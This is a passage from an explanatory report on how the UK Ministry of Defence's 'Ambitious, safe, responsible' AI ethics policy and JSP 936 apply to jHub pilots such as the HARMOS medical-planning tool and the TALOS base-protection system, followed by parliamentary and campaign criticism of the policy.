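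The MPs therefore proposed a fund, within the existing procurement budget, to scale up successful innovations. On 4 April 2025 they published the ministry's reply, *Government response to Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK Defence* (House of Commons Defence Committee, 2025). The ministry launched UKDI three months later. UKDI's budget could help jHub's best pilots survive, but only if UKDI does not spend most of it on new ones.

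## What does the "Ambitious, safe, responsible" policy ask of a jHub pilot?

A jHub pilot of an AI tool has to follow the same ethical policy as any other AI project in UK defence, even if the trial is short and the product is already on sale. The Ministry of Defence published the policy alongside the Defence AI Strategy in June 2022, and in November 2024 it turned the policy's five principles into detailed duties. Riskier projects have to do more, so a tool that drafts documents should need less checking than one that helps guard a base.

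### The five principles

The principles appear in an annex to the Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022). In practice they mean:

- Human-centricity: the team assesses how the system will affect people, including civilians and the targets of military action, and weighs the benefits against the harms.
- Responsibility: identified people answer for the system's results and can control it. Without them, nobody may deploy it.
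- Understanding: users know enough about the system and its limits to do their own jobs properly, and somebody can audit the system or its outputs.
- Bias and harm mitigation: those responsible look for unfair or harmful results and reduce them, including when the system changes or moves to a new setting.
- Reliability: the team shows that the system is secure and performs within set limits, and keeps testing it.

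The ministry wrote the principles with the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government body that later became the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. The unit's *Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence* (2022) describes the partnership. The ministry and the centre consulted more than 100 experts over 18 months. An ethics panel also advised them. Its members came from universities, the arms company BAE Systems and Article 36, which campaigns for tighter controls on weapons. But a senior ministry official chaired the panel, which had no power to make decisions and took no part in the policy on autonomous weapons.

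The ministry rules out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", but it does not rule out all AI in weapons. A person doesn't always have to approve each shot, because setting the system's limits in advance can be enough. The ministry gives the example of a ship under attack from hypersonic missiles, where a human might react too slowly. The flexibility makes sense for that ship, but it makes the standard hard to check from outside, since what counts as appropriate varies from case to case.

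A ministerial statement in Hansard, the record of Parliament, confirmed that the controls cover all military AI throughout its life. In the policy, the Ministry of Defence also committed to follow British safety law and, where defence is exempt, to achieve results at least as good so far as practicable. That law generally requires employers to keep risk as low as reasonably practicable, which means reducing it until any further reduction would take far more money or effort than it is worth. It is therefore hard to justify leaving out an inexpensive safeguard, such as having a doctor read each draft of a medical plan.

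### From principles to duties

The detailed duties are in Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), the Ministry of Defence's rulebook for AI. Its public first part, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), uses "must" for what teams are required to do and "should" for what is only recommended.

The policy clearly covers pilots. Its rules apply as soon as a team sees that it might use AI, which for jHub happens well before a pilot starts. They apply at every technology readiness level, and trials units are among the bodies that must follow them. They also cover commercial products, because bought-in AI must meet the same standard of confidence as AI built for the ministry. The rules exempt only public search engines, predictive text and common office tools whose output carries little risk.

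Each project needs an ethical risk assessment at the outset, and another whenever a change in its scope or outputs could alter the risk. Moving a tool from a pilot into service would almost certainly count. The resulting rating determines who can approve the project:

| Ethical risk | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Minor or moderate | The command, which can delegate the decision |
| Major | A body that oversees the whole of defence, such as the ministry's investment committee |
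| Severe or critical | The second permanent secretary, or exceptionally a minister |

The rating measures the risk that remains if the safeguards work as intended, so a team that overestimates its safeguards gets an easier route to approval.

Every command must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer (RAISO). jHub's parent command has one, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a progress report on these officers. RAISOs make sure their organisation has proper checks and report on them each year, but they don't test or certify individual systems. Delivery teams manage most risks, so a jHub pilot also needs its own accountable people.

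The ministry acknowledges that JSP 936 describes an "ideal end state". Teams that can't yet comply should understand the risk and plan how to do so. *Supporting Resources*, a page from an ethics tool made with the ministry's science laboratory, lists the guidance's risk assessment toolkit as unavailable to the public. A companion page, *The UK's AI Principles*, recommends starting with the toolkit's five-question primer.

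The DAIC added a practitioner's handbook in early 2026. Whittaker's *AI and Defence*, an article for the law firm Burges Salmon, describes the handbook's templates for "model cards" and "system cards", which record what an AI system is for, how well it performs and where it fails. The handbook's chapter on law and ethics was unfinished when Whittaker wrote the article.

The ministry promised to review JSP 936 at least every two years, so a review was due by November 2026, but no revised version seems to be public. In the Ministry of Defence's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), a letter to staff that June, defence leaders did promise to develop the legal and ethical framework and produce a new strategic approach to AI.

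### Applying the principles to HARMOS

HARMOS, the planned tool for drafting medical plans, falls under JSP 936, which covers AI that supports planning decisions. The Ministry of Defence didn't cite "Ambitious, safe, responsible" in its December 2025 notice to suppliers, but some of the notice's requests fit the policy's principles well.

Human-centricity requires jHub to identify and assess the effects on both the 50 or so planners who would use the tool and the troops. The troops would never see the software, but they have more at stake because their care would depend on the plan. The tool could help prevent illness and injury by making better use of past lessons.

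The notice is less complete on responsibility. jHub owns the project and people would review the drafts, but the ministry doesn't identify who is accountable for a faulty plan. It could be the medical officer who reviewed it or the commander who accepted it. If the pilot succeeds, jHub hopes to pass the tool to DMS Digital, apparently the digital team of the Defence Medical Services, and accountability would have to be settled again.

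Data lineage helps understanding by letting a planner trace the sources of the risks in a draft, but it can't show which risks the tool left out. Some of the planned users aren't medics and might not notice those omissions. JSP 936 recommends an expert check wherever AI supports important or risky decisions, so a medical officer should probably read every draft. The finished plan must also state that AI helped to produce it.

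The old exercise reports that the tool would search could introduce bias, because they reflect where the forces have gone before and whom they sent. If few of the reports covered hot climates, for example, or few of the troops were women, the tool might miss risks that matter in those climates or to women. jHub would need to look for such gaps and protect any personal health details in the records.

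Reliability is where the notice is thinnest, because the ministry gives no acceptable error rate. Under JSP 936, teams must define performance targets and consider any that the existing method already had to meet. A short pilot can find common faults but is poor at ruling out rare ones. Suppose that reviewers check *n* independent drafts and find no serious omissions. At 95% confidence, the highest omission rate *p* that fits this result is given by:

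(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

After 50 clean drafts, the true error rate could still be as high as about 6%. Showing that it is below 1% would take about 300 clean drafts. jHub could reach that number by testing the tool on past deployments, where the forces already know what went wrong, if it first removed the reports on those deployments from the tool's records.

None of these gaps shows a breach. The notice was a short, early alert to suppliers, and the public rules don't require one to name an accountable person or include a risk assessment. Error rates usually go in the later, detailed specification. But because the duties begin when a team first considers AI, jHub should have had at least an initial assessment by December 2025, and MPs could reasonably ask to see it.

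HARMOS would probably get a minor or moderate rating, since it only drafts documents for people to correct. The command could then approve it without referring it higher. But that rating would depend on careful review, and a medical officer with 20 drafts to approve in an afternoon would provide little protection against errors.

### Why TALOS is a harder case

If TALOS, the base-protection system, mistakes a lost hiker for an intruder, it may give the operator options that include an attack. The operator makes the decision, so TALOS appears from public descriptions to satisfy the policy on human involvement. But much of what TALOS does is sort and filter information for decision-makers, and the Ministry of Defence warned in the policy that this can complicate human control and responsibility.

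JSP 936 gives special attention to AI used "in kinetic effects", meaning physical force. This would probably cover TALOS if its equipment for acting on threats includes weapons, but the public descriptions don't specify whether it does. TALOS's software is also American, so the command's RAISO must be satisfied that the software meets British policy.

TALOS's second phase began before the 2022 policy, and its third began a year before JSP 936. Teams running older AI should follow the new rules as far as possible and assess the risk where they can't. No ethical assessment of TALOS appears to be public.

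### Does jHub's appetite for risk conflict with the policy?

jHub's appetite for risk mainly concerns wasted money, whereas the policy is about the risk that somebody gets hurt or treated unfairly. A team can easily accept a lot of the first and very little of the second.

In the policy, the ministry told teams to explore ambitious ideas instead of rejecting them at the design stage. It compared AI to electricity, where planners first decide what a system should achieve and engineers then make it safe. The comparison is slightly too reassuring, because engineers understand electrical faults far better than they understand how an AI system will behave in a new setting.

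Small pilots do have a safety advantage, because they expose faults while a few dozen people are using a product, before the ministry has committed to it for years. JSP 936 also requires teams to involve users in development and testing, which jHub's method does well. How much a small pilot protects people depends on the design of the trial. A bad AI draft harms nobody if planners write their own plan as usual and compare the two, but if they use the draft on a real deployment, the troops bear the risk, however small the pilot. The HARMOS notice doesn't specify which approach jHub would take.

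The opposing concern is that the policy could slow pilots down. In 2018 jHub aimed to start a pilot within six weeks of finding a promising match. Under today's rules, that period would have to include legal advice, an ethical risk assessment and checks on the supplier's data. Separate rules also apply if the trial counts as research on human participants.

In the 2025 progress report, the Ministry of Defence identified a shortage of qualified staff as the biggest challenge across all its organisations and described its adoption of responsible AI as "at a formative stage". The ethics panel had already heard that "Responsible AI is not free", according to *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024). Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow reviewed JSP 936 in June 2026 and found that the methods, guidance and skills for applying it all needed more development; Pulse Augur, a research news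 aggregator, carries part of their abstract.

*Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that recent reforms have sped up British defence procurement without necessarily dealing with what is particular to AI. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Knack, Shute and Ashurst, 2026) points out that good assurance can itself save time, but finds that both supply and demand for assurance services are limited. In their June 2026 letter, defence leaders urged staff to "be bold" and go faster. They also promised to explore with the government's AI Security Institute how to evaluate any model rapidly. Rapid evaluation could help jHub more than most teams, because jHub has few staff and tries many products.

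For jHub, time pressure on assurance is probably a bigger danger than its stated appetite for risk. A product can look good in a pilot partly because nobody had time to search for its rarer faults, and the pilot then becomes evidence for buying it. The second ethical assessment, before the product enters service, is the best chance to catch this.

### Criticism from the House of Lords and others

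In December 2023 a House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems published *Proceed with Caution*. The committee supported the aim of being ambitious, safe and responsible but found that "aspiration has not lived up to reality" (summary of the report, UK Parliament, *Aspiration vs reality*, 2023). It wanted human control at every stage of a weapon's life, an official definition of autonomous weapons, an international agreement on them and a ban on AI in nuclear command. In *Lords*, an article based on an interview with the committee's chair, Salerno-Garthwaite (2023) reported that procurement would also have to keep pace with innovation.

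The government replied two months later in the Ministry of Defence's *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024). It agreed about human control and accepted that accountability can't pass to a machine. It also promised that the document that became JSP 936 would be published in early 2024, though the public version is dated November. But it refused to define autonomous weapons, because it feared campaigners would use any official definition as the basis for a ban.

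TALOS shows why the definition matters. The committee's "partially" autonomous category included weapons with some autonomy in identifying or classifying targets. If TALOS counts as a weapon system, it would probably fit this category, even though a human decides whether to attack. The government objected that such wording could cover systems that people tightly control. That is true, but the committee wanted to ban only weapons that can't comply with international law, and the category would at least help Parliament identify which systems to ask about.

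In response to the Lords committee, the government accepted that it had more to do on openness about the ethics panel and promised to publish the panel's minutes. In the Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 27 September 2024* (2024), officials describe the new RAISOs as "in the foothills" of their task. The committee also wanted the panel to advise on autonomous weapons, and the government replied that the panel's remit already allowed this. That remit evidently wasn't enough in 2022, when the panel had no part in the policy on these weapons.

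Others thought the whole exchange too narrow. Critics in Computer Weekly's *Government insists it is acting responsibly on military AI* complained that the government had ignored other ethical perspectives and merely confirmed a course it had already chosen. In *Proceed in Harmony* (2024), the campaign group Drone Wars considered even the Lords' conclusions "hardly radical" and noted that the committee's members came from the political and security establishment. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank that had commented on drafts of the Strategy, welcomed many of the commitments in 2022 but wanted a separate panel on extreme risks from military AI.

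Most of this criticism concerns weapons and has little bearing on jHub's medical projects. The committee's most relevant demand for those projects was that the ministry put its principles into practice. The government replied that the ethics panel had already considered a report on how three research and development projects applied those principles. It didn't name the three, so it is unknown whether any of them was jHub's.
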